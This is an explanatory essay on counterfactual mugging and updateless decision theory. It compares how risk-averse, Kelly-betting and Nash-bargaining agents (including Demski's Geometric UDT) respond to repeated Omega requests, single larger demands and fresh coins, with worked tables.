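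Fresh coins are different because they change the probabilities as well as the amounts. With two fresh coins, the worst result is −$200, the chance of doing at least $10,100 better is 3/4, and the chance of doing another $10,100 better is 1/4. The *p*⁷ agent now values paying at

−200 + 10,100 × (*r*(3/4) + *r*(1/4)) ≈ $1,149

and accepts, although paying twice on one coin would be worth about −$42. One head is enough for a large gain, and a 3/4 chance counts for much more than an even one.

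Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, found the same pattern in the bet that Samuelson offered at lunch. For an agent whose utility is linear in money and who has *r*(*p*) = *p*², one bet is worth −25 and a hundred are worth about 4,005. The agent would accept any series of three or more bets, but only if it judges the series as a whole and then keeps to its plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. If it decides one bet at a time and knows when the series ends, it will refuse them all, by the same backwards reasoning as in Samuelson's proof. Like an updateless agent, a resolute agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start.

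Thoma argues that a resolute agent should also consider the many other risks in its life, and that it will then behave almost like an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. Other risks also limit the result for one coin. Suppose the *p*⁷ agent already stands to win or lose $10,000 on an unrelated fair coin. By the same formula, its first payment to Omega adds about $1,170 to the value of its whole position and the second adds about $1,146, but each later payment subtracts about $21, so the agent should pay twice and stop. The first two payments are worthwhile because Omega's reward could make up for a loss on the other bet. A fixed attitude to risk can therefore lead an agent to pay only some requests on a single coin, although with Nesov's sums this requires extreme caution and another gamble.

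### A bargain between heads and tails

If the weight comes from the prior, from care or from an attitude to risk, the agent can weigh policies before it looks at the particular deal. A suggestion that Demski credits to Garrabrant and Diffractor instead divides the prior into hypotheses that bargain over what the agent will do, and the weights then follow from their agreement. Demski mentions Nash bargaining as one possible method.

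Here the bargaining parties are two versions of the agent, one that cares only about its payoff on heads and one that cares only about its payoff on tails. The disagreement point is what each party would get if they failed to agree. A party's gain from a policy they could agree on is its payoff under that policy minus its payoff at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution excludes any policy that would make either party worse off than no agreement, then selects the remaining policy with the largest product of the two gains.

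An invented example uses Nesov's exchange rate but gives the tails party something to gain. If the parties agree, Omega provides $1,000 on tails, and the agent may hand back any part of it. On heads, Omega pays $100 for every dollar it predicts the agent would have handed back. If the parties don't agree, neither party gets anything.

| Gain on tails | Gain on heads | Product of gains | Expected value at 50-50 |
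|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | 0 | $500 |
| $750 | $25,000 | 18.75 million | $12,875 |
| $500 | $50,000 | 25 million | $25,250 |
| $250 | $75,000 | 18.75 million | $37,625 |
| $0 | $100,000 | 0 | $50,000 |

An agent that maximises expected value with equal weights hands back the whole $1,000. The Nash solution is to hand back half, because the product falls to zero if either party gets nothing. The Nash choice also doesn't depend on the units each party uses to measure its gain. Counting the heads gains in cents would multiply every product by 100, so the same row would still have the largest product.

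This agreement is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other available agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Any such agreement maximises some weighted sum of the two parties' gains, provided that the parties can also agree to mix policies at random. On a graph with the gain on heads along one axis and the gain on tails along the other, the Pareto-optimal agreements lie on the outer edge of the available ones. Through any point on that edge you can draw a straight line with no available agreement beyond it, and the slope of the line gives the weights. An agent that started with those weights and maximised expected utility could do no better than the agreed policy.

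For a Nash agreement between two parties, the weight on heads is the gain on tails divided by the sum of the two gains, which in the example is 500/50,500, or 1/101. The party that gains more dollars gets less weight per dollar. With these weights, all five rows of the table are worth about $990, so the agreement is only tied for best. The rows tie because the agreements in this example lie on a straight line. If the edge of the graph were curved, a single agreement could be best.

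This is what Demski means by saying that a fair coin might not get 50-50 weight. The agent still believes the coin is fair, and the weight of 1/101 reflects the terms on which the parties settled. If Omega instead paid only $1 on heads for each dollar handed back, each party would gain $500 and the weights would be equal. The weight also depends on measuring both gains in dollars. Calling it a probability therefore assumes that a dollar on heads is as good as a dollar on tails, which the parties didn't need to assume to reach their bargain.

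Nesov's own problem is harder to treat in this way. Demski admits that the tails branch only loses if the agent pays, and gets nothing from the heads branch in return. Demski asks the reader to imagine that paying Omega some of the time is part of a larger bargain between hypotheses, but calls the idea hand-wavy and lists a sensible version of bargaining-based UDT among the unsolved problems.

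## How does the bargained answer change as the stakes or the number of requests grow?

Demski's small calculation is in the last footnote of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Omega will ask for $100 five times, all based on the same coin flip. The agent has $500 whichever way the coin lands, so if it pays every time, it will have nothing left on tails. It chooses how often to pay by maximizing the product of the money it would end up with on heads and the money it would end up with on tails.

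| Requests paid | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. The first payment multiplies its wealth by 21 on heads and takes a fifth of its money on tails. The second nearly doubles its wealth on heads and takes a quarter of what it has left on tails. A third would add 49% on heads but take a third of the remainder on tails, lowering the product of the two wealth levels by just under 1%. An agent that gave heads and tails equal weight and maximised expected value would pay all five times.

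Demski justifies the product by Nash bargaining between the two outcomes, assuming that each party gets $0 if they fail to agree. The tails party then has a reason to bargain, because $300 is better than nothing. The numbers would change under a different assumption about what each party gets without an agreement.

The product depends on how many requests the agent pays, not which ones, so paying on the fourth and fifth visits is as good as paying on the first and second. The agent also doesn't need to know how many visits are coming. If it pays whenever one more payment would raise the product, it will pay twice and then refuse.

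Demski gives only this table. The other calculations below are illustrations on the same terms.

### If the agent could choose the amount

Suppose the agent starts with wealth *w* on both outcomes and can hand over any amount *x* on tails, and that Omega pays *r* dollars on heads for each dollar handed over. The product of final wealth is

(*w* + *rx*)(*w* − *x*) = *w*² + (*r* − 1)*wx* − *rx*²

This rises at first and then falls. Setting its slope, (*r* − 1)*w* − 2*rx*, to zero gives the best payment:

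*x* = *w* × (*r* − 1) / 2*r*

Omega pays $100 for each dollar the agent hands over, so the agent should hand over 99/200 of its wealth, or 49.5%. If it has $500, that is $247.50. If the agent can only pay in hundreds, it pays $200, because that is slightly closer to $247.50 than $300 is.

If Omega paid $2 for each dollar, the agent would hand over a quarter of its wealth, and at $10 for each dollar it would hand over 45%. The share stays below half however much Omega pays. By contrast, an agent that maximised expected value with equal weights would hand over everything whenever *r* was greater than 1.

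The formula fixes a fraction of wealth, so the answer depends on how large Omega's requests are compared with the agent's wealth. Multiplying both by a thousand doesn't change the answer. With $1,000 on each outcome instead of $500, the agent would pay all five requests.

The agent therefore has to know its total wealth before it can judge an offer, unlike a maximiser of expected dollars. A reader raised this point under *The Geometric Expectation*, Garrabrant's post on geometric averages. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so maximising Demski's product also maximises the geometric mean of final wealth. The reader considered a coin flip that pays either one cent or $100. The geometric mean of the prizes is only $1, which seems absurdly low. But if the reader starts with $1,000, the geometric mean of final wealth is about $1,049, so the flip is worth about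 $49, close to its expected value of $50. Another commenter described the rule as maximising your bank account, not the addition to it.

In Demski's weekly story, the agent needs an income to keep paying, so the bargained answer depends on that income. Suppose the agent has the same income every week and no savings, and that each party values its whole discounted stream of money. The agent should then pay every week if its weekly income is at least about $202, which makes the $100 payment no more than 49.5% of its income. With an income of $150, it should pay in roughly three weeks out of four.

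Demski stipulates that the agent can afford the payments. If that means they take less than half its income, the agent pays forever under this bargain, which gives it no reason to feel foolish in the hundredth week. The agent in the footnote stops early because five payments would take all it has.

### The same rule in gambling

A commenter under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* pointed out that an ordinary bet is a sort of counterfactual mugging. A bettor agrees to pay if one outcome occurs in return for being paid if the other does. If nobody enforces the debt, the loser faces much the same choice as someone whom Omega asks for $100.

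Gamblers have a rule for how much to stake, known as the Kelly criterion. As Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, states it, the rule is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the policy with the largest product of final wealth also has the largest value of

½ log(wealth on heads) + ½ log(wealth on tails)

This is the expected logarithm of wealth for a fair coin. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) derives a general formula for bets at any odds. For Omega's terms, the formula gives the same answer, which is that the gambler stakes 49.5% of their wealth.

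So Demski's agent makes the same choices as an agent that has logarithmic utility and gives heads and tails equal probability, like the one in the earlier examples of risk aversion. Does bargaining explain anything that risk aversion doesn't?

Kelly's own argument for the rule doesn't apply to a single coin flip, because it concerns what happens over many bets. Kelly imagined a gambler who gets the results of games over an unreliable private wire while bets are still open. Suppose the wire is right 60% of the time and bets pay even money. Staking everything on every game gives the highest expected wealth, but the gambler will almost certainly go broke eventually. Kelly showed that a gambler who stakes 20% of their wealth each time will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead.

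This result depends on a long run of independent bets and on being able to reinvest the winnings. Kelly stresses that it does not depend on how much the gambler values money. One-coin repetition meets neither condition, since every visit repeats the same result and no prize from heads can help the agent on tails. Kelly also considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should maximise his expected winnings by betting the whole dollar every time. If Omega flipped a fresh coin every week and asked for $100 from an agent that could always afford it, similar reasoning would favour paying every time.

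In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, Garrabrant gives a different argument for the same rule, an argument that applies even to a single bet. Before a coin lands, two possible future selves have a stake in the decision. If the coin has a 60% chance of heads and Garrabrant has $100, the heads self owns $60 and the tails self $40. Each bets its own money on the outcome in which it exists. At even odds the two bets partly cancel, leaving $20 on heads, which is the Kelly bet.

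The same reasoning works for Omega's coin. Each self owns $250. The heads self stakes its $250 on heads to win $25,000. Suppose the tails self could also take the opposite bet at the same odds, staking its $250 on tails to win $2.50. Together the two bets gain $24,750 on heads and lose $247.50 on tails, which matches the formula.

When the agent can't take both sides of a bet, *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* has the selves bargain by Nash's method, with no money as the disagreement point, as Demski also assumes. Garrabrant thinks an agent that stakes everything takes the tails self's share for the greater good. This would be fine if the heads self could send back some of its winnings, but it can't.

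Bargaining therefore gives an agent that values every dollar equally a reason to act as though it didn't. This adds to the theory, since Demski had assumed that money has linear value. But an observer who saw the agent pay twice and stop couldn't tell from that whether it was bargaining or merely risk-averse.

*Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* notes that if an agent's utility is already the logarithm of one dollar plus its wealth, bargaining between its selves leads roughly to maximising the expected logarithm of that logarithm. With $500 and a free choice of amount, such an agent would give Omega about $182 instead of $247.50. Garrabrant is not sure about taking the logarithm twice, partly because a person who seems to have logarithmic preferences may only have picked up the habits of Kelly betting.

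### One large demand or several small ones

For the agent in Demski's footnote, repetition and a single mugging with higher stakes can lead to different payments.

| What Omega asks of an agent with $500 | What the agent pays on tails | Product of final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| One demand for $200 | $200 | 6,150,000 |
| One demand for $400 | $400 | 4,050,000 |
| One demand for $490 | $490 | 495,000 |
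| One demand for $500 | nothing | 250,000 |
| Five requests for $100 | $200 | 6,150,000 |
| Ten requests for $50 | $250 | 6,375,000 |
| Any amount the agent chooses | $247.50 | 6,375,625 |

If Omega makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand, the agent accepts any amount below 99% of its wealth ($495 here), as the agent with logarithmic utility does. This limit is twice what the agent would pay if it could choose the amount, because the product is symmetric around its peak.

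So the agent would pay a single demand for $400, but would pay only $200 in total if Omega asked for $100 five times. In this range, Omega gets more from the agent by making one large demand than by repeating a small one. The agent would prefer to pay less than $400, but its only alternative to the single demand is to pay nothing and give up the whole reward on heads.

As with risk aversion, the difference comes entirely from how Omega divides the total. If a single mugging let the agent choose among $0, $100, $200 and so on up to $500, the agent would again choose $200. Smaller requests bring the total paid in the repeated version closer to the $247.50 the agent would pay if it could choose any amount. With ten requests for $50, it would pay $250.

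The agent can also divide a single demand by randomizing its decision. In a comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski suggested accepting Omega's offer finitely many times, or some fraction of the time, to get some of the benefits of updatelessness without "sacrificing too much" in particular branches. A critic had objected that nobody can both eat a cake and keep it. Demski replied that an agent with several cakes can eat some and keep others, and can even cut up a single cake, which corresponds to a mixed strategy (a policy of choosing at random with fixed probabilities). Demski thought the point about a single cake was splitting hairs, but it matters a good deal when comparing repeated muggings with a single mugging at higher stakes.

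Suppose Omega demands $500 once, and the agent pays with a probability of 49.5%. Omega's simulation of the agent independently pays with the same probability, so on heads the agent wins $50,000 49.5% of the time. The agent's expected final wealth is $25,250 on heads and $252.50 on tails, the same as if it had paid $247.50 for certain. If Omega demands $400, the agent should pay with a probability of about 62%. If Omega makes five requests for $100 each, the agent should pay two of them and pay a third with a probability of 47.5%. The expected payment is $247.50 in all three cases.

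If the parties can agree on random policies, Omega gains nothing by raising its demand or repeating it more often once the total has passed $247.50. Repetition and a single larger stake lead to the same expected trade, so the commenter who asked why anyone should study repetition was right to question it for this kind of bargain.

A bargaining agent also differs from a risk-averse one in its use of random policies. For an agent that maximises expected utility, a random policy is worth the average of the policies it mixes, so it can never beat the best of them. An agent with logarithmic utility would refuse the $500 demand and pay the $400 demand for certain. The bargaining agent mixes in both cases because each party values its own money linearly, so the tails party values a 50.5% chance of keeping $500 the same as a certain $252.50. *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* lets the agent bet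 any amount, which makes random choices unnecessary and makes its bargain match the Kelly rule exactly.

A series of requests can still differ from one request if Omega changes its terms without warning. Suppose it first offers only $2 on heads for each dollar paid on tails, and lets the agent choose the amount. An agent with $500 that expects no further offers pays $125. Omega then comes back about the same coin and offers $5 for each dollar. The agent now has $375 on tails and would have $750 on heads, so it maximises

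(750 + 5*y*)(375 − *y*)

and pays another $112.50, making $237.50 in all. If Omega had offered $5 from the start, the agent would have paid only $200. An agent that knew both offers were coming would refuse the first and pay $200 on the second.

This is a problem for any agent that sizes bets one at a time, though one that planned for possible later offers could avoid it. It doesn't arise in Demski's example because Omega offers the same terms on every visit.

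### Does the coin's probability change with the stake?

Demski's footnote shows a bargaining agent paying only some requests, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that a bargained probability itself depends on size.

When the agent pays $247.50, the gains over a disagreement point of $0 are $252.50 on tails and $25,250 on heads. The weight on heads is the tails party's share of the total gain:

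252.50 / (252.50 + 25,250) = 1/101

If an agent with $5 million could choose the amount, it would pay $2.475 million, and the weight would still be 1/101. The weight stays the same because Omega's terms are always 100 to 1, and any agreement between paying nothing and paying everything is optimal only at the weight that balances those terms.

As in the earlier bargaining example, that weight makes every row of the table equally good, here at $500 each. The weight alone gives the agent no reason to prefer paying twice to paying five times or never, so the bargain determines how much the agent trades.

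This matters for a more definite version of the bargaining theory that Demski later proposed in *Geometric UDT*. Demski notes that the agreed policy is also best under some prior, though usually not the agent's "honest" one, and describes the procedure as using a "fair" prior instead. In the five-visit example, the honest prior gives heads a probability of 1/2 and the fair prior gives it 1/101. But using the fair prior isn't enough here, because it also permits policies that the bargain rejects, so the agent has to remember the agreement as well as the weight on heads.

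The total at stake does affect the weight in one limited way, because the bargain rules out equal weights once the agent starts refusing requests. An agent with $5,000 on each outcome would pay up to 25 requests for $100 on one coin. If Omega makes only ten requests, the agent pays them all, which is consistent with any weight on heads of at least 1/101, including one half. If Omega makes fifty, the agent stops at 25. With a weight of one half it would keep paying, so only 1/101 fits, and the weight stays there however many more requests Omega makes.

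The weight would keep changing only if Omega's terms changed too. Suppose Omega's reward is $10,000 for the first payment and halves with each later one, so the second earns $5,000 and the third $2,500. An agent with $500 would again pay twice. This time the weight does explain where it stops, since any weight on heads between 1/51 (about 2.0%) and 1/26 (about 3.8%) makes the second payment worthwhile and the third a mistake. An agent with $1,500 would pay three times, which requires a weight between 1/26 and 2/27 (about 7.4%).

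In that example, the bargained weight depends on how large the requests are compared with the agent's wealth, as Demski suggested. This is because each payment buys less than the one before, which isn't true of Omega's original offer.

### Separate coins

The same method can compare one coin with separate coins. Two separate coins give four equally likely branches, so the bargain has four parties, and the agent should maximise the geometric mean of final wealth across all four branches.

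If the agent starts with $500 and pays two requests that depend on the same coin, it ends up with $20,500 or $300. The geometric mean is

√(20,500 × 300) ≈ $2,480

If each request has its own coin, two heads leave it with $20,500, one head and one tail with $10,400, and two tails with $300. The mixed result happens in two of the four branches, so the geometric mean is

(20,500 × 10,400 × 10,400 × 300)^(1/4) ≈ $5,080

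The bargaining agent therefore prefers fresh coins, although the expected final wealth is $10,400 in both versions. With fresh coins, only one of the four parties ends up poorer than it started, compared with one of two with a single coin.

The difference is larger over five requests. If a single coin decides all five, the agent pays two of them. With a fresh coin for each request, its best policy is to pay whenever Omega asks, unless the first four coins have all landed tails. It then has only $100 left, and paying again would leave it with nothing, so it should refuse the fifth request. The geometric mean of final wealth under this policy is about $17,300, roughly seven times the best it can do with a single coin.

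The agent can afford to keep paying because a single head gives it another $10,000, which it still has when later coins land tails. Kelly's argument depends on this reinvestment and on independent bets, which fresh coins provide. If Omega let the agent choose how much to pay each time, the agent would pay 49.5% of its current wealth after every tail. Each new coin would then multiply the geometric mean of its wealth by 5.05, so five coins would take it from $500 to about $1.64 million. On a single coin, the agent can gain that factor only once, so its geometric mean can't exceed $2,525 however many times Omega asks.

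## Does the bargained answer depend on who bargains and what happens without a deal?

In Demski's five-visit example, the tails party agrees to pay $200 because it would have nothing without an agreement. A different assumption about that disagreement point can change the result.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) faced the same choice in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, where they imagined moral theories bargaining over what an unsure person should do. They point out that the bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if the parties failed to agree. The task is to pick a disagreement point that gives sensible results. Their candidates include the worst available result for each party and a lottery that puts one party in charge. The table applies these two to an agent that has $500 and can hand over any part of it. It also includes Demski's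 assumption and the possibility that the agent refuses.

| What happens without a deal | Heads party has | Tails party has | What the agent pays under the bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither party has any money | $0 | $0 | $247.50 |
| Each party gets its worst available result | $500 | $0 | $250 |
| A fair lottery puts one party in charge | $25,500 | $250 | $250 |
| The agent refuses to pay | $500 | $500 | nothing |

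The first three assumptions lead to almost the same payment. The fourth, which Demski's later theory implies, rules out any payment.

### Geometric UDT

Demski worried in *Geometric UDT* that a superintelligent machine built on UDT might never act on what it learns about human values. Suppose humans value either puppies or rainbows, and the prior gives each possibility one half. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true, the machine will find out what humans value and make that, because doing so has an expected value of 95, against 50 for always making rainbows.

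The trouble comes from hypotheses that Diffractor named "nosy neighbors". Under a nosy puppy hypothesis, puppies also have value in the world where humans love rainbows. Likewise, rainbows have value in both worlds under a nosy rainbow hypothesis. Always making rainbows is now worth 200 if the rainbow hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false, or 100 on average. Making what humans value is still worth 95. UDT therefore makes rainbows even when it can see that humans love puppies.

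Demski's remedy is to let the hypotheses bargain, with the behaviour of an updateful agent as the disagreement point. The agent chooses the policy *π* that maximises

∏ᵢ [ E(*u* | *Hᵢ*, *π*) − E(*u* | *Hᵢ*, *b*) ]

Here *Hᵢ* is one of the hypotheses in the prior, *b* is the policy an updateful agent would follow, and E(*u* | *Hᵢ*, *π*) is the expected utility of *π* if *Hᵢ* is true. Each bracket is one hypothesis's gain over the updateful policy, and ∏ means the agent multiplies the gains together. An updateful machine would make puppies for puppy lovers, so expected utility under the puppy hypothesis is 90 without a deal. Always making rainbows would reduce it to 0, which rules that policy out.

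Demski doesn't apply the formula to counterfactual mugging, so the applications below are illustrations. The bargaining parties are the two hypotheses, heads and tails. An updateful agent refuses to pay, so without a deal each party keeps what it already has. If the agent pays *k* requests on one coin, the heads party gains $10,000*k* and the tails party loses $100*k*, so the tails party rejects any such deal. It would also reject a deal to pay a single request for $100*k*, for the same reason. Raising Omega's reward doesn't help, because the tails party receives none of it.

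The agent therefore refuses to pay in a standalone mugging, whatever the stakes and however many requests are made. Demski had admitted in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that the mugged branch "simply loses out", which was a difficulty there but is now the theory's verdict. In the five-visit example, ending up with $300 now counts as a loss of $200. The parties would also no longer accept a trade once but reject it a hundred times, because they now reject it even once.

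The nosy rainbows example has the same structure as a mugging. Always making rainbows, rather than what humans value, adds 100 for the rainbow hypothesis and takes 90 from the puppy hypothesis, so it is a good trade on average. A rule that protects the puppy hypothesis from this trade will also protect the tails party from Omega's trade.

### Objections to the formula

A commenter under *Geometric UDT* thought UDT had been right about the rainbows, because if both hypotheses care equally about both worlds, there is no point in finding out which one is true, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed, provided that "50% rainbows and 50% puppies" describes what we actually want. But Demski argued that if it describes our uncertainty about our true values, Geometric UDT is better by those values, whatever they turn out to be.

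That last claim fails for nosy hypotheses. If the rainbow hypothesis is true, always making rainbows is worth 200, while making what humans value is worth only 100. Demski reaches much the same conclusion in an unfinished draft left below the reply, writing, "now I think I see your point?" Geometric UDT does guarantee that no hypothesis does worse than it would under an updateful agent. In a mugging, that guarantee costs an expected $4,950 per request.

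Demski also raises a problem with pairs of hypotheses that have exactly opposed utilities. If a policy helps every other hypothesis but leaves such a pair unaffected, the pair's gains are zero. The product of the gains is then also zero, so the formula ranks the policy no higher than the updateful one. A hypothesis in which Omega doesn't exist would cause the same problem, since the agent's decisions about Omega have no effect there. The agent could leave unaffected hypotheses out of the product, but any hypothesis that stands to lose would remain in it.

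Another commenter noticed that if a policy leaves two parties much worse off than the updateful policy would, both of their gains are negative, and the product of those gains is positive. The formula therefore needs the usual condition that no party may end up below the disagreement point. The commenter thought this condition was easy to add.

### A veto for every sequence of flips

Fresh coins made paying much safer in the earlier calculations, but they don't help if each complete sequence of flips is a separate party and no party may do worse than it would if the agent refused to pay.

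Suppose Omega flips *n* fresh coins, and take any policy that pays at least once in some sequence. Follow that sequence to the first flip at which the agent would pay on tails. Before that flip the agent would have refused every request, so it has won nothing and lost nothing. Now let that flip land tails, and every later flip too. The agent pays $100, and because Omega rewards only heads, it never gets anything back. This sequence ends in a loss of at least $100, so the version of the agent that lives through it vetoes the policy. The only policy that survives is never to pay. (If the agent pays at random, the same argument gives an expected loss.)

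With a hundred coins, the all-tails sequence has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, yet it blocks "always pay", which has an expected gain of $495,000. It does so because the all-tails party must lose nothing when the disagreement point is refusal, whereas it only needed to have some money left when the disagreement point was $0.

### One party or many

The agent could instead treat "Omega is flipping fair, independent coins" as a single hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, paying gains $4,950 per flip on average. If it is the only party, the product has one factor, so Geometric UDT gives the same result as ordinary UDT, and the agent always pays.

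Two fresh coins are enough to show how much depends on the division.

| Parties | Gains if the agent always pays | Bargained policy |
|---|---|---|
| One: "two fair coins" | $9,900 | always pay |
| Two: first coin heads, first coin tails | $14,950 and $4,850 | always pay |
| Four: one for each sequence | $20,000, $9,900, $9,900 and −$200 | never pay |

In the middle row, the party whose first coin lands tails loses $100 on that coin but expects to gain $4,950 on the second. The coins, the sums and the disagreement point are the same in all three rows.

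A second version of the formula in *Geometric UDT* raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability. Demski says this makes the answer depend less on how one divides the prior. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt weight their moral theories in the same way, and explain that splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its probability makes no difference, because *x*ᵃ × *x*ᵇ = *x*ᵃ⁺ᵇ. But heads and tails are not copies of each other, so treating them as separate parties replaces an average gain of $4,950 with a gain for one and a loss for the other, and no exponent can make that loss acceptable.

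A commenter raised a different objection, that the exponents would give unlikely hypotheses more weight whenever expected values fell below 1. This seems mistaken, because changing the units in which a party measures its gains doesn't change the Nash choice.

A party can also block payment because of what it assumes about the offer. Suppose one party represents Nesov's fair coin and a second represents No-mega, which rewards refusal. An updateful agent refuses Omega, so the No-mega party gets its $10,000 without a deal and would lose by any agreement to pay. Ordinary UDT refuses only if No-mega is fairly likely, but Geometric UDT refuses even if No-mega has a probability of one in a million.

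The lizards who reward updateful behaviour have the same power, because the disagreement point already gives them what they want. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* asks whether bargaining could justify mostly ignoring Lizard World, on the grounds that its demands are too greedy. But if the disagreement point is updateful and Lizard World is a separate party, the lizards get what they want however improbable they are.

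Demski suggests a weaker standard for priors so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite. A policy might only have to suit a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the right one. Applied to coin flips, this standard would distinguish repeated requests on one coin from requests on fresh coins. Suppose the agent needs the consent of parties that together hold 99% of the prior probability. It would refuse any number of requests on one coin, because the tails party holds half the probability. It could always pay on seven fresh coins, because only the all-tails sequence loses, and that has a probability of 1/128. This would fit Demski's intuition that fresh coins are more tempting, but the 99% threshold is arbitrary, and at 98% six coins would be enough.

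### An offer in each direction

The heads party in Nesov's problem has nothing that the tails party wants. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which Chris Leong and the pseudonymous Cousin_It devised independently, each party has something the other wants. In the version in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 on either heads or tails, while one that always refuses gets nothing.

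If an updateful agent treats its two possible decisions as unrelated, it refuses to pay on both sides. Without a deal, both parties then get nothing, and a deal brings each of them $9,900. The deal still works at higher stakes as long as the offers stay balanced. With *k* offers in each direction, each party gains $9,900*k*. However, an updateful agent that expects to act alike on both sides may pay without any bargaining, because its own payment is evidence that Omega will reward it.

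Now suppose the offers are unbalanced. Omega makes one reverse offer, in which the agent pays $100 on heads and receives $10,000 on tails. It also makes many of its ordinary requests on the same coin. If the agent accepts the reverse offer and pays *k* ordinary requests, the product of the gains is

(10,000*k* − 100)(10,000 − 100*k*)

The product of the two parties' gains is largest at *k* = 50, where the heads party gains $499,900 and the tails party gains $5,000. If Omega makes two hundred requests, the agent pays fifty and refuses the rest, even though each dollar is worth the same to it and it may be rich enough to pay them all. An agent that gave heads and tails equal weight would pay all two hundred.

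Here the size of the trade affects the answer without any assumption about the agent's wealth. The limit is fifty payments because they use up half of the $10,000 that tails gets from the reverse offer. With two reverse offers, the limit would be a hundred payments.

The weight on heads, calculated from the gains as in the earlier examples, also falls from one half when Omega makes one ordinary request to about 8% when it makes ten and about 1% when it makes fifty or more. As before, equal weights fit until the agent starts refusing requests. This result is closer than that of a mugging on its own to Demski's suggestion that a fair coin's weight might be "sensitive to size", and it gives a concrete version of the "larger bargain" that Demski asked readers to imagine.

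A single request with a higher stake again differs only in that the agent can't divide it. If Omega demanded $8,000 in one payment alongside the reverse offer, the agent would accept, since the tails party would still gain $2,000. If the agent could randomise, it would pay with a probability of about 62.5%, for an expected payment of $5,000, the same total as the fifty small payments.

A reverse offer can also overcome the all-tails veto. Suppose the first of many fresh coins comes with offers in both directions, and the later coins come with only the ordinary requests. After the first flip, the agent is $9,900 ahead in every sequence. It could then pay after each of the next ninety-eight tails and still be ahead.

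### One bargain or many

The parties agree to the fifty payments only because they bargain over all the offers together. If they settled each offer separately, the tails party would veto every ordinary request and the heads party would veto the reverse offer, so both would end up with nothing.

The parties might also add requests to the bargain one at a time. They could first pair the reverse offer with one ordinary request, which brings each of them $9,900. If that agreement becomes the new disagreement point, the second request would cost the tails party $100 and bring it nothing, so the agent stops after one payment. If the original disagreement point stays in place, the agent makes fifty payments. An agent that moves the disagreement point after every deal therefore treats repetition differently from a higher stake. It would accept a single request for $5,000 paired with the reverse offer,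 but would pay only the first of fifty requests for $100.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found the same dependence in a moral example. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on reducing extinction risk or on helping homeless people. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory, which gives far more weight to the donation, and to common-sense morality, which gives far more weight to the killing. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each. If they bargain over both together, she lets the two die and spends the money on reducing extinction risk, which is the option each theory prefers in the decision it gives more weight. On Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's scale, where the best outcome for either theory scores 10, the joint bargain gives both theories 9, while the two coin tosses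 give each an average of 0.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this dependence as a fault. Nobody can bargain over every decision they will ever face, so a usable theory should give much the same advice under many narrower descriptions of the same situation. Maximising expected value with fixed weights meets this requirement, as long as the decisions are suitably separate. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse overall than at least one version of that approach.

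Joint bargaining isn't always better for both parties, either. Suppose one arrangement pays $600 on heads and $200 on tails, and a second lets the parties divide $1,000 however they like. If they settle each arrangement separately by Nash's rule, they split the $1,000 equally, for totals of $1,100 on heads and $700 on tails. If they bargain over both together, they have $1,800 to share, and the product of their gains is largest when each gets $900, so the heads party would rather settle separately.

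In *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, Perles and Maschler considered parties whose options change as uncertainties resolve, so that someone might gain by delaying. Under their solution, the parties always prefer to agree at once. The solution is super-additive, which means that neither party gets less from a joint bargain than from separate bargains added together. Rosenmüller (2011), in *The Maschler-Perles solution*, describes it as the only super-additive solution that also meets the usual covariance conditions, which stop the choice of units from affecting the result.

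That could suit muggings on one coin, where there are two parties. But *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982) shows that the axioms behind it already contradict each other with three parties. If each sequence of coin results counts as a party, two fresh coins give four parties.

The economist Roger Myerson proved a more general result about timing in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981). He showed that if a rule for choosing a group's outcome is Pareto-optimal and meets a linearity condition, it must be utilitarian, meaning it maximises a sum of the parties' utilities with fixed weights. Roughly, linearity requires the same result whether the group applies the rule before or after it learns how an uncertain event turned out.

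Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with a weaker condition, concavity, under which no party loses by settling the matter early. It also requires that removing options the rule would not have chosen leaves the choice unchanged. The only rules that pass are utilitarian ones and egalitarian ones, which give everyone equal gains. Nash's solution is Pareto-optimal and meets the requirement about removed options, but it is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian. So it must fail concavity, as it does in the $600 and $200 example.

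The three rules give very different answers when Omega makes one reverse offer and two hundred ordinary requests on the same coin.

| Rule | Ordinary requests paid | Gain on heads | Gain on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, with equal weights | 200 | $1,999,900 | −$10,000 |
| Nash | 50 | $499,900 | $5,000 |
| Egalitarian, in dollars | 1 | $9,900 | $9,900 |

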